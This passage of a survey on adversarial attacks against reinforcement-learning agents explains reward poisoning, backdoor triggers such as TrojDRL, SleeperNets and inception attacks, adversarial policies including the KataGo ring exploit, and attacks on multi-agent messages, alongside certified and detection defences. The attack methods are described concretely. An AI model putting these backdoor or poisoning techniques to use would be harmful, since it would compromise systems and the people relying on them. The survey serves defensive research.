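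In general, the true score of the defence policy is at least as high as its score under the poisoned rewards. The agent can calculate the poisoned score, which gives it a guaranteed minimum for its true score. When the agent knows the margin, it can find the policy efficiently by linear programming. McMahan and colleagues write that this defence can't be computed efficiently, but that seems wrong for the known-margin case.

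On the four-state chain, the best policy had a true score of 0.34, the attacker's target −0.42 and the defence policy 0.03. (The caption that gives these results appears to swap the target's true and poisoned scores, but the surrounding argument only makes sense if −0.42 is the true one.) But Banihashem and colleagues show that in some problems the defence can be worse than following the attacker's target.

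The defence's main weakness is that the agent has to know the attacker's margin, or at least an upper limit on it. McMahan and colleagues object that a victim is unlikely to know the attacker's exact algorithm. If the robot expects a margin of 0.1 and the attacker alters the rewards slightly more to create a margin of 0.11, no alternative trails by exactly 0.1. The robot then finds nothing suspicious and goes slow, as the attacker intended. Assuming an upper limit doesn't help if the attacker exceeds it.

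### Learning despite a limited amount of corruption

Another approach assumes that the total corruption is limited, but assumes nothing about the attacker's goal. It measures performance by regret, the total reward the learner loses over T episodes compared with always using the best policy. Regret is based on the true rewards, even though the learner sees corrupted ones.

This differs from an older line of research in which an adversary chooses new rewards in every episode and the learner is judged by those rewards. A robot that does well by poisoned rewards, by contrast, is doing what the attacker wants. Algorithms for the older problem can achieve low regret whatever rewards the adversary chooses, as long as the transitions stay fixed. If the adversary can also change the transitions without limit, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret per episode falls to zero.

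Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, gave the first guarantee for learners whose rewards and transitions can both be corrupted. Their algorithm doesn't need the total corruption C as an input, and its regret grows with C. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reduced the bound, but it still grew with the square of C. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reduced it to roughly √T + C.

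The table shows the bounds for a million episodes, each with a total reward between 0 and 1. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the size of the problem, so only the growth with C is meaningful. "None" means the bound exceeds a million, the most any learner could lose.

| Total corruption C | (1 + C)√T + C² (Lykouris and colleagues) | √T + C² (*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms*) | √T + C (Wei and colleagues) |
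|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 111,000 | 11,000 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | None | None | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | None | None | 11,000 |

No algorithm can do much better than the last column. The √T term comes from learning from noisy data and is there even without an attacker. To see why regret must also grow with C, imagine two tasks with two policies each. In one task, the first policy earns 1 per episode and the second earns nothing. In the other, the rewards are swapped. The attacker uses the whole budget to make both policies earn nothing for the first C episodes. The learner can't tell which task it faces during those episodes, so in at least one of the tasks it loses at least C/2 on average. Wei and colleagues credit the formal lower bound to Tianhao Wu and others, who had already matched it with an algorithm that needs to know C.

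Wei and colleagues remove the need to know C by running several such algorithms, each of which assumes a different amount of corruption. Assuming more corruption makes an algorithm harder to fool but slower to learn. The learner picks one of the algorithms at random in each episode and compares their results over time. If an algorithm does worse than its guarantee allows, it must have assumed too little corruption, and the learner can stop relying on it.

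The missing factors limit the guarantee's practical value. In one of the algorithms they use as a building block, the corruption term is C multiplied by the number of states and the number of actions. With 100 states and four actions, a C of 10,000 adds 4 million to the bound. An attacker who fully corrupted just 1 per cent of a million episodes could therefore leave the learner with no guarantee, although it might still perform well.

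The way of counting corruption matters even more. Rakhsha and colleagues count a change only when the agent takes an action whose reward has changed. Wei and colleagues' attacker commits to its changes before each episode, and they measure the episode's corruption as the largest change to any state and action, whether or not the learner encounters it. Suppose an attacker keeps the robot's reward for going fast at 1.5. Under the first method, the total hardly grows once the robot has learned to go slow. Under the second, it grows by the same amount in every episode, so C grows in proportion to T and the bound becomes useless. The guarantee therefore covers attackers who interfere occasionally, but not the persistent attack that Rakhsha and colleagues describe.

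These results apply to problems small enough to represent in a table. For linear MDPs, in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, Wei and colleagues achieve the √T + C bound only with an algorithm too slow to run. Their efficient algorithm has a bound of about √((1 + C)T), which is 100,000 for a million episodes and a C of 10,000. They left open whether the √T + C bound is possible for a more general class of function approximators. Neural networks trained in practice usually have no such guarantee.

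### Backdoors

The attacks above affect the agent's behaviour all the time, so a developer who tests the finished policy with true rewards may notice that it performs worse. A backdoor avoids this by letting the agent perform normally until it observes a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a screen. The agent then does what the attacker planned.

Suppose the robot has a camera, and the attacker wants it to act recklessly whenever it sees a certain sticker. To the robot, "working" and "working with a sticker in view" are different states, and it can learn a different action for each. The attacker adds the sticker to a small share of the training images and changes the rewards only at those steps. The robot behaves much the same when the sticker is absent, so ordinary testing won't reveal the problem unless a tester happens to show the robot the sticker.

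Kiourti and others demonstrated this kind of attack on Atari games in 2019 with TrojDRL. They poisoned as little as 0.025 per cent of the training data, or one step in 4,000. The resulting agents played about as well as clean ones until the trigger appeared, when their performance collapsed. Defences developed for image classifiers didn't work on these agents.

TrojDRL gives fixed rewards for obeying or disobeying the trigger, which may not be enough when actions have long-term consequences. With the sticker in view, a single reckless step followed by normal driving is worth 3.62 less than going fast, so a bonus of 1 for going reckless would not change the robot's choice, but a bonus of 4 would. SleeperNets, introduced in 2024, instead adjusts each poisoned reward to cancel out the value of what happens next. The attacker can estimate that value because they see a whole episode before the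 agent learns from it. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, who introduced SleeperNets, prove that the attack succeeds in the limit for any MDP, and it did better than earlier attacks in six test environments.

This can require rewards far outside the normal range. If γ is 0.99 and rewards never exceed 1, an agent can lose up to 100 in future reward by taking an action that ends a run early. A developer could easily spot a reward large enough to make up for that, or could cap all rewards at 1. In 2025, Rathbun and others published "inception" attacks, which keep every reward within the normal range. The attacker finds steps at which the agent did well, adds the trigger to the observation and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The agent then learns that the target action leads to good results when the trigger is present. These attacks succeeded every time in several environments, with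 little effect on ordinary performance. They require access to the agent's training records, which a member of the public who clicks on adverts would not have.

In 2025, Vyas and others put a backdoor into a component of the training software, where it survived complete retraining of the agent. They planted another in a finished agent without using any training data. Checking rewards and observations for tampering would not stop either attack.

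Further training in a clean environment does not reliably remove a backdoor. Q-learning updates only the entries for states the agent visits, so if the sticker never appears, the robot's table keeps its false entry for "working with a sticker in view". In a neural network, clean training may gradually remove the trigger's effect because states share parameters, but this is not guaranteed.

Bharti and others (2022) proposed a defence that cleans a policy's observations and leaves the policy itself unchanged. They collect observations from an environment known to be clean and find the main directions in which these vary. When the agent is in use, the defence removes the part of each observation that lies outside those directions. If the trigger lies entirely outside them, the defence removes it completely, and the agent's performance is provably close to optimal given enough clean data. The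 method worked on two Atari games.

It has trouble with triggers that look like a normal part of the game, as Vyas and others showed on Breakout in 2024. They found that these triggers still produced unusual activity inside the agent's network, and trained a detector to recognise it, using activity from clean runs. Both defences need an environment the defender knows is clean. The detector was tested on only one game, and an attacker who knew about it could try to train a backdoor whose internal activity looks normal.

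## Other agents as a means of attack

An attacker who shares an environment with the victim may not need access to the victim's sensors, motors, rewards or code. A driver can cut in front of a self-driving car, and a trader can place orders that appear in a rival program's market data. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out that such attackers have to work within physical limits. Another driver can affect what a car's camera records, but can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear.

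### How an opponent becomes part of the environment

A Markov game extends the MDP to several agents, each with its own actions and rewards. With two agents, the transition function T(s′ | s, a, b) depends on the victim's action a and the other agent's action b. If the other agent follows a fixed policy σ, the victim faces an ordinary MDP with the transitions

T_victim(s′ | s, a) = Σ σ(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

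where the sum runs over the other agent's actions. The other agent can therefore change the victim's transitions just by behaving differently. Suppose a second machine works on the robot's factory floor and keeps cutting across its path. This can make going fast as dangerous as oiling the floor would. A robust MDP could cover this danger, but only if its uncertainty set included everything the other machine might do.

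The same step works in the other direction. If the victim's policy π is fixed, the attacker faces an MDP with the transitions

T_attacker(s′ | s, b) = Σ π(a | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

where the sum now runs over the victim's actions. As with the meta-MDP, the attacker can solve it by ordinary reinforcement learning, without knowing the victim's weights. The result is an adversarial policy, which makes the victim fail by acting in the shared environment. Gleave and colleagues consider a fixed victim realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a policy and then freeze it.

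Suppose a victim in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An attacker who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the attacker averages 0.25 per game, while nobody can average more than 0 against a perfect player. The difference of 0.25 is the victim's exploitability. In a game too large to solve, an adversarial policy gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better attacker may exist.

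The attacker in this example is a poor player, since anyone who always plays scissors will beat it. An adversarial policy can likewise defeat a strong victim but lose to a weak opponent.

### Robots that fall over without being touched

Gleave and colleagues attacked policies that Bansal and others had trained for games between two simulated robots. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. These policies had learned by self-play, in which an agent practises against current or earlier versions of the players in its own training run. They trained for 680 million to 1,360 million steps. Each attacker trained with PPO for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

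The adversarial blocker won 86 per cent of its games, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker. It stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without touching it. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone did not explain the result.

To find out how the attack worked, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observation with a fixed, typical starting position.

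| Blocker | Wins when the runner can see it | Wins when the runner cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | About 1% |

The runner played worse when it couldn't see a normal blocker, but its play recovered almost completely when it couldn't see the adversarial one. The attack must therefore have worked through the runner's observations, even though nobody had tampered with them. Hiding the blocker is still not a safe defence, because this blocker had trained against a runner that could see it, and a new one might learn to obstruct a runner that couldn't.

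The attack was less effective in other games. In sumo wrestling between humanoid robots, the attacker would lose at once if it fell, so it knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the attacker won only 62 and 45 per cent, less than the best normal opponents. The attacker did poorly against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because it controlled only 15 numbers in the victim's observation instead of 24. But four-legged robots are probably also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer numbers to manipulate.

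Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut that blocker's win rate to about 10 per cent. But the runner lost its ability to play against normal blockers unless its training included them too. Even with mixed training, the normal blocker's win rate rose by about ten percentage points. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the retrained runners. Retraining had apparently made the runner harder to confuse, but the new attackers won at least as often as the original one by lying in the runner's path and tripping it.

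### The attack on KataGo

These robots were not especially good at their games, so a more capable victim might have resisted the attack. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns to place stones on a grid, capture the opponent's stones by filling all the empty points next to them, and try to control more of the board. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses the network to explore possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

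The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights, which makes this a grey-box attack. Their method differs from ordinary self-play in three ways:

1. The attacker plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves, because it is trying to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
2. When the attacker searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
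3. Training starts against an early, weak version of KataGo and moves on to stronger versions, then to versions that search more.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules that KataGo had trained on. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one Nvidia V100 chip, or 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. With a simple rule against early passing, KataGo beat it in all 1,000 test games.

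Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched program, using 2,223 GPU-days, which they estimate was about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives a share of 10 per cent, based on a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute. The table shows the new attacker's results against KataGo without the patch.

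| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helped, but not enough to be a practical defence, even allowing for the small number of games in the last two rows. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and at 10 million visits it needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

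The attacker wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's, then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group in time, which amateurs do easily. Instead, it usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, often until one move before the attacker captures the whole ring. KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network had learned a local method of judging whether a group of stones was safe, and that this method failed on large rings.

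The attacker had not become better at Go than KataGo, since amateurs beat it easily. People could also copy its strategy. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move. The trained attacker won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, but other people have since used its strategy against several other leading programs. Keeping a network private therefore does not make it safe if attackers can study a similar one.

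### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on circular positions, which opened 0.08 per cent of its practice games. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo that used only 32 search visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days. It won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring of stones.

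Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence, along with two other defences. The first was iterated adversarial training, in which they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training a new attacker against the latest KataGo. For the second, they trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. Convolutional networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, while a transformer can relate distant points directly. If local processing had caused the weakness, the new architecture might have removed it.

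| Defence | Attack | Attacker's compute as a share of the victim's | Attacker's win rate (victim's visits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 6% | 91% (512) |
| Circular positions, December 2023 | Circular | 13% | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) |
| Circular positions, May 2024 | Circular | 9% | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of training | Circular, from the final round | 26% | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) |
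| Nine rounds of training | Circular, from a separate attacker | 5% | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | Circular | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

In the new gift attack, KataGo needlessly let the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then take one back. Taking one back would have recreated an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, so the attacker could revive a group that had seemed dead. When KataGo searched more, the gift attack's success fell faster than that of the circular attacks.

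All the attackers from the nine rounds used rings, which differed in size, location and what lay inside them. People find these differences subtle and defend against every version in the same way. The network learned to resist each version it met, usually winning over 95 per cent of games against the latest attacker, but didn't reliably recognise the next one. The training also seems to have weakened its ordinary play, as the original KataGo won 66 per cent of games against the final network when both used 4,096 visits.

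The transformer's defeat shows that this weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. It is weaker evidence that such attacks need little compute, because training the attacker took more than four times as much compute in total as training the victim. Most of that went on the original attack on KataGo, and the additional training took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the victim.

Nevertheless, the defences made attacks harder. The separate attacker in the fifth row did well at 512 visits, but its progress stalled at higher levels of search, whereas the original attack on KataGo had carried over to them quickly. Small percentages can also represent a lot of computation, as that attacker needed 1,401 GPU-days, or about two weeks on 100 chips.

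Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, so they suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Finding the attacks is harder, since the attacking half of the nine rounds used 18 times as much compute as the defending half. For some games, there are searches that need less compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations where agents fail and doesn't need to train an attacker. Another suggestion is to keep updating the victim while attackers are trying to learn from it, so that the attacker's problem is no longer a fixed MDP.

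Researchers and developers have continued to change network architectures. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* presents a network that mixes convolutional and transformer blocks, partly to deal with circular patterns. Tseng and colleagues report that this hybrid was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still failed on some circular positions. KataGo has since added transformer networks, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that they misread complicated fights less often. This improvement in ordinary play is little evidence of how they would fare against a newly trained attacker.

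### Average strength and worst-case strength

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he had a two-stone handicap, an advantage meant to offset KataGo's greater strength. Before the match, he said that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

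The expert on Wang and colleagues' team gave a KataGo bot a nine-stone handicap and still won. Wang and colleagues note that a human professional with nine extra stones would beat practically any opponent. The two results involved different versions of KataGo, so they don't measure the same program's average and worst-case strength, but they show how far apart the two can be. A player far weaker than Shin at ordinary Go could give the program an enormous advantage and still win, because he knew which mistake it would make.

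Self-play may help explain the gap. A program that practises against itself meets opponents with the same blind spots, so neither side learns to build the ring or escape from it. Tseng and colleagues consider this the most likely remaining cause, but did not test it by training a comparable program in another way. Training against a varied population of opponents, or with methods that aim for unexploitable play, might work better.

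### Attacks on cooperating agents

In a two-player zero-sum game such as Go, some policy is guaranteed to do no worse than the value of the game against any opponent, though training may not find it. Collaborative tasks have no such guarantee, and Gleave and colleagues note that even the best policy for one like driving may be exploitable because it relies on other people behaving sensibly.

*SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023) surveys 57 papers on attacks on trained agents and defences against them, with particular attention to groups of agents. Besides adversarial policies and changes to actions and observations, it identifies two kinds of attack that need a group. An attacker can intercept and alter the messages between agents, or can control one agent and send harmful messages from it.

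One compromised agent can corrupt the estimates of all the others. Suppose five robots share estimates of an obstacle's position, and each adopts the average of the four estimates it receives. The honest robots start with the correct position, but a compromised robot always reports a position 4 metres away from it. After one round, every honest robot is wrong by 1 metre. If they pass on their new estimates, the error grows to 1.75 metres in the second round and approaches 4 metres over further rounds. Using the median of the four estimates instead would keep the honest robots' error at zero.

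Real systems are harder to check, because the agents may learn their own way of communicating during training. CommNet, which Standen and colleagues describe, combines the internal outputs of its agents' networks and shares the result. The shared numbers have no agreed meaning, so a designer cannot check them against the facts.

Damage can also spread without messages. An agent's teammates are part of its environment, so when one of them misbehaves, the others face transitions they didn't train for. In 2020, Lin and others altered the observations of one agent in a team playing the video game StarCraft II, choosing changes that made it act against the team's interests. The team's win rate fell from 98.9 per cent to zero. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that targets one agent and then the teammates that come to its aid.

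Many defences for groups extend those for single agents. *SAJA* (2025) uses three of them in its experiments. The first, ATLA, is the training against a learned attacker described earlier, but the attacker now tries to lower the whole team's reward. The second, PAAD, trains a "director" network to pick a harmful action, then searches for an observation that makes the agent take it. The third, M3DDPG, trains each agent to expect harmful actions from the others.

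Sun and others proposed a certified defence against false messages in 2023. The agent makes a separate decision from each of many small subsets of its messages and then combines the decisions. Suppose it receives ten messages, of which at most two are false, and counts the decision from each pair as a vote. At least 28 of the 45 pairs contain no false message, so any action with more than 17 votes must have a vote from at least one of those pairs. The method can't help if at least half of the messages are false. It also works badly if the agent needs to combine many messages to understand the situation, because each decision uses only a few.

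A certificate for messages does not protect an agent from what other agents do. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on a victim through neutral agents in a multi-party environment. Defences against altered observations had no effect on this attack. Retraining the victim would require anticipating the attack and knowing the number of attackers, and the retrained victim's robustness collapsed when the attackers retrained and their number changed. Standen and colleagues describe the same limitation across deep reinforcement learning, where adversarial training tends to protect an agent only against the attack used in training.

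## How claims of robustness are tested

An agent that withstands one attack may fail against another, so the weakest evidence of robustness is that the agent kept its return under the attacks its developers happened to try. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is a harder test. The strongest evidence is a certificate, which proves that no attack within a stated budget can reduce performance below a stated level.

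Attacks give an upper bound on an agent's worst-case return, and certificates give a lower bound. If the most damaging known attack lowers the return to 80 and a certificate guarantees at least 30, the true worst case is between 30 and 80. A better attack or a better proof would narrow that range.

The upper figure can fall a long way. For example, KataGo's training on circular positions stopped the original attacker but not the retrained ones.

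### How weak attacks make defences look strong

Many attacks on observations follow a gradient, so they fail if the gradient is uninformative. Suppose a robot brakes when its distance sensor reads less than 5 metres. An obstacle is 4.4 metres away, and an attacker can change the reading by up to 0.2 metres. The attacker can raise the reading only to 4.6, so the robot still brakes. A developer then adds a defence that rounds every reading to the nearest metre. The true reading becomes 4 and the robot brakes, but the attacker's reading of 4.6 becomes 5 and the robot doesn't brake.

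The defence has made the robot less safe, but a gradient attack won't reveal this. A tiny change to 4.4 doesn't alter the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. The fast gradient sign method therefore doesn't change the reading, and the robot appears to withstand the attack. An adaptive attacker would ignore the rounding when calculating the gradient, or try several readings.

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven of nine recent defences for image classifiers relied on uninformative gradients, and they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. They also listed warning signs of this problem, such as a single-step attack doing more damage than one that takes many small steps, or a larger budget doing no more damage than a smaller one. In 2020, Tramèr and others broke 13 more defences, even though the developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks.

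### Certifying a whole run

The certificates described earlier for agents trained with the penalty each cover a single action. In Bank Heist they covered 98 per cent of actions, which would still leave about 20 steps in a run of 1,000 at which an attacker might change the action. A changed action could lead the agent to states that nobody had checked, so the certificates do not guarantee anything about its return.

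Certifying every action is also more than the agent needs. In Pong, it hardly matters what the agent does while the ball is moving away from it. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead certify the total reward of a run and let individual actions change. Their method, a form of randomised smoothing, works as follows:

1. Add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each observation before the policy uses it, both in training and in use.
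2. Run the noisy agent many times without an attack and record the total reward of each run.
3. Choose a target for the total reward and calculate a lower bound p, with 95 per cent confidence, on the probability of reaching it.
4. Calculate Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ), where B is the attacker's budget. The agent still reaches the target with at least this probability under any attack within the budget.
5. Repeat the calculation for other targets, and combine the results into a lower bound on the average total reward.

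Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The budget B limits the square root of the sum of the squares of all the attacker's changes over the whole run, so the attacker can use most of it when changes affect the outcome most.

| Budget divided by noise (B/σ) | Guarantee if p = 0.90 | Guarantee if p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
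| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The method works because the noise hides small changes. If B is small compared with σ, an altered observation with noise looks much like an unaltered one with slightly different noise, which the agent has already shown it can handle.

The corresponding proof for image classifiers doesn't carry over directly, because an attacker who watches the agent's actions can infer something about the noise so far and choose the next change accordingly. The altered observations then no longer follow a shifted normal distribution. Kumar and colleagues prove that this doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the worst case is no worse than one in which the attacker uses the whole budget on a single number in the first observation.

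They tested the method on single rounds of Pong, on Freeway, and on two simple control tasks, Cartpole and Mountain Car. On Pong and Cartpole, the smoothed agent's certified average reward exceeded what an undefended agent earned under an actual attack. The smoothed agent's own reward under attack was well above its certificate, possibly because the certificate was loose or the attack was weak. The attack estimated the effect of each change by averaging over 128 samples of noise, but the agent acts on a single sample that the attacker can't predict.

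### How much a certificate on return covers

Kumar and colleagues call their bound tight because an attacker can achieve it in at least one game, but it can be very loose in others. They could not produce a useful certificate for a full game of Pong, in which the first player to score 21 goals wins. An attacker needs about five times the budget to spoil 25 rounds as to spoil one, because the budget is the square root of a sum of squares. But the agent can't tolerate five times the noise, since it has to see the ball in every round. The bound must also hold for games in which one early mistake ruins everything that follows, which doesn't happen in Pong.

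The budget is also small compared with those of earlier attacks. Changing each of the 7,056 pixels in a frame by 0.001 was often enough to halve an undefended agent's score. That change has a size of 0.084, and over a round of 100 frames the combined change has a size of 0.84. To keep B/σ at 1, the developer would need noise with a standard deviation of 0.84 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which would make the ball hard to see. The certificate is therefore more useful against attackers who change only a few frames.

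The guarantee also depends on the test runs representing the conditions of use. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 runs per setting, which took a little over an hour for rounds of Pong. A developer could rarely run that many tests on a physical robot, and a certificate from a simulator may not hold if the real dynamics differ from the simulated ones.

### Alternatives to policy smoothing

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies both individual actions and the total reward. One method smooths the total reward. Another finds the actions an attacker could cause at each step and searches the resulting runs. This can give a tighter bound, but the search can grow quickly: if an attacker could choose between two actions at each of 20 steps, there would be about a million runs to check. The paper applies the certificates to agents trained with several existing methods, including adversarial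 training, on two Atari games, a driving task and CartPole.

Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, criticise CROP's bound on total reward as loose and say that it covers only attackers who don't adapt during a run. They are judging a competing method, though they also report weaker results for CROP in their own experiments. Their method searches for the worst distribution of runs within a stated distance of the unattacked distribution. To cover attacks on actions as well, the agent deliberately takes a poor action with a certain probability, and the certificate bounds how much an attacker can gain by changing a given number of actions.

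Mu and colleagues report higher guarantees than policy smoothing, particularly on Freeway, though the advantage shrank as the noise increased. This claim needs some caution because no valid method that knows only the attacker's budget and the distribution of unattacked rewards can guarantee more than Kumar and colleagues' bound. In a game where the total reward depends on a single number in the first observation, an attacker can reach that bound for every target at once. Any real improvement must come from estimating the distribution of unattacked rewards more accurately.

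Another way to obtain a certificate is to limit how sensitive the policy's network is to its inputs. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) proves that pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero, can never worsen a bound based on this sensitivity. In experiments on three simulated robots, pruning improved certified robustness by up to 25 per cent while keeping at least 95 per cent of ordinary performance.

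Pedley and colleagues claim more in their title than their theorem proves, because a better bound doesn't guarantee a more robust policy. Suppose two parts of a network compute 5x and −5x, so their sum is always zero. Pruning one leaves an output that changes with x. The bound improves because the weights are smaller in total, but the network has become more sensitive. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose, and it includes the very large constant α from the SA-MDP theorem.

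### Certificates against poisoned data

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on recorded runs, some of which an attacker may have altered. *COPA* (2022) introduced the first certificates for this case, covering both the action in each state and the total reward. Its basic method divides the recorded runs into separate groups, trains one policy on each group and lets the policies vote on every action. Each poisoned run can corrupt only the policy trained on its group.

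For example, suppose 50 policies vote on the robot's speed, with 35 voting for fast and 15 for slow. A poisoned run can change at most one vote, which reduces the lead of 20 by 2. Nine poisoned runs therefore can't change the decision, however much the attacker has altered them. *COPA* includes three ways of combining the policies, some of which also use votes from recent steps.

This approach protects against attackers who alter a few runs as much as they like, but not against those who alter many runs slightly. With 50 policies, even a unanimous vote is guaranteed to hold against at most 24 poisoned runs. The TrojDRL attack changed as little as one training step in 4,000. If each recorded run lasted 1,000 steps, such an attack could affect a quarter of all runs. Using more policies raises the limit, but leaves each policy with less data to learn from.

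### The largest error a policy can tolerate

The certificates above start with a budget and calculate the guaranteed performance. A designer may instead know what performance is acceptable and want to know how accurate the sensors must be. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that calculates this for a given policy. One motivating example is an aircraft collision avoidance system whose designers used an approximate model of its observations.

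The method needs a model of the environment, including the probability of each observation in each state. It finds the largest δ such that changing any of these probabilities by up to δ lowers the policy's value by no more than an acceptable amount. A larger δ gives an attacker more options, so the worst-case value never increases as δ rises. The method can therefore find the largest acceptable δ by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

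In the earlier example with states L and R, suppose the label is correct 95 per cent of the time. An agent that follows it has an average value of 9.5. If the designer needs at least 8, the search first tries δ = 0.5, which is too large because it lowers the value to 4.5. It then tries 0.25, which gives 7 and is still too large, and 0.125, which gives 8.25 and is acceptable. The search eventually settles on 0.15, so the label has to be correct at least 80 per cent of the time. Finding the answer to within one part in 10 million takes 24 halvings.

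For policies with memory, the answer depends on whether the errors can change with the history of the run. Kraske and colleagues illustrate this with a rover that measures the size and texture of sand before deciding whether to cross it. Large sand is safe only if it is smooth, and small sand only if it is angular. Suppose the sand is large and angular, so the rover should go around. Misreading the texture as smooth will send the rover into the sand if it has measured the size correctly, but will keep it safe if it has already mistaken the sand for small.

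A fixed fault in the texture sensor has the same error rate in both cases, so some of its errors help the rover. An attacker who can see what the rover has already measured can cause only the harmful errors. The tolerable error is therefore never larger for history-dependent errors than for fixed ones. The time needed to compute it grows polynomially with problem size for history-dependent errors, but may grow exponentially for fixed ones. Kraske and colleagues report that their approach can handle problems with tens of thousands of states, far fewer than a system using camera images would need.

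The method assumes that observations the model treats as impossible in a given state stay impossible, so its results can be misleading. If the designer assumes that the label is always correct, the method allows no false labels and reports that the policy can tolerate any δ up to 1. To test how a policy copes with a particular error, the designer has to give that error some probability in the original model.

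### Detecting an attack

Wu and colleagues include detection among the main families of defence. A detector has to distinguish attacks from normal variation and give the agent a safe response, but it doesn't have to make the policy robust. AD3, which Tekgul and others introduced in 2022, learns from clean runs how often each of the agent's actions follows each other action. During use, it measures how far the agent's recent actions differ from this pattern and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

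Detecting an attack from the pattern of an agent's actions requires enough recent actions to estimate that pattern, so an attack that changes one crucial action may escape. A lower detection threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, which can outnumber the real ones if attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches every attack and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of clean runs. If one run in 1,000 is under attack, only about 9 per cent of alarms are real, and an agent that shuts down at every alarm would stop about ten clean runs for each attacked one.

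Some attacks cannot be detected from an agent's observations and actions, even in principle. Franzmeyer and others call an attack "illusory" if the agent's observations remain consistent with the dynamics it expects. In the example with L and R, the agent sees a random sequence of labels when there is no attack. If an attacker always swaps the labels, the sequence is still random with the same probabilities, but an agent that follows the labels earns nothing. A detector that could see the rewards would notice the attack quickly.

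Franzmeyer and others also define attacks that allow only a small difference between what the agent sees and what it expects. In their experiments, these attacks were harder to detect than earlier ones, both for automated detectors and for people. They recommend protecting the hardware and the wider system as well as improving detectors.

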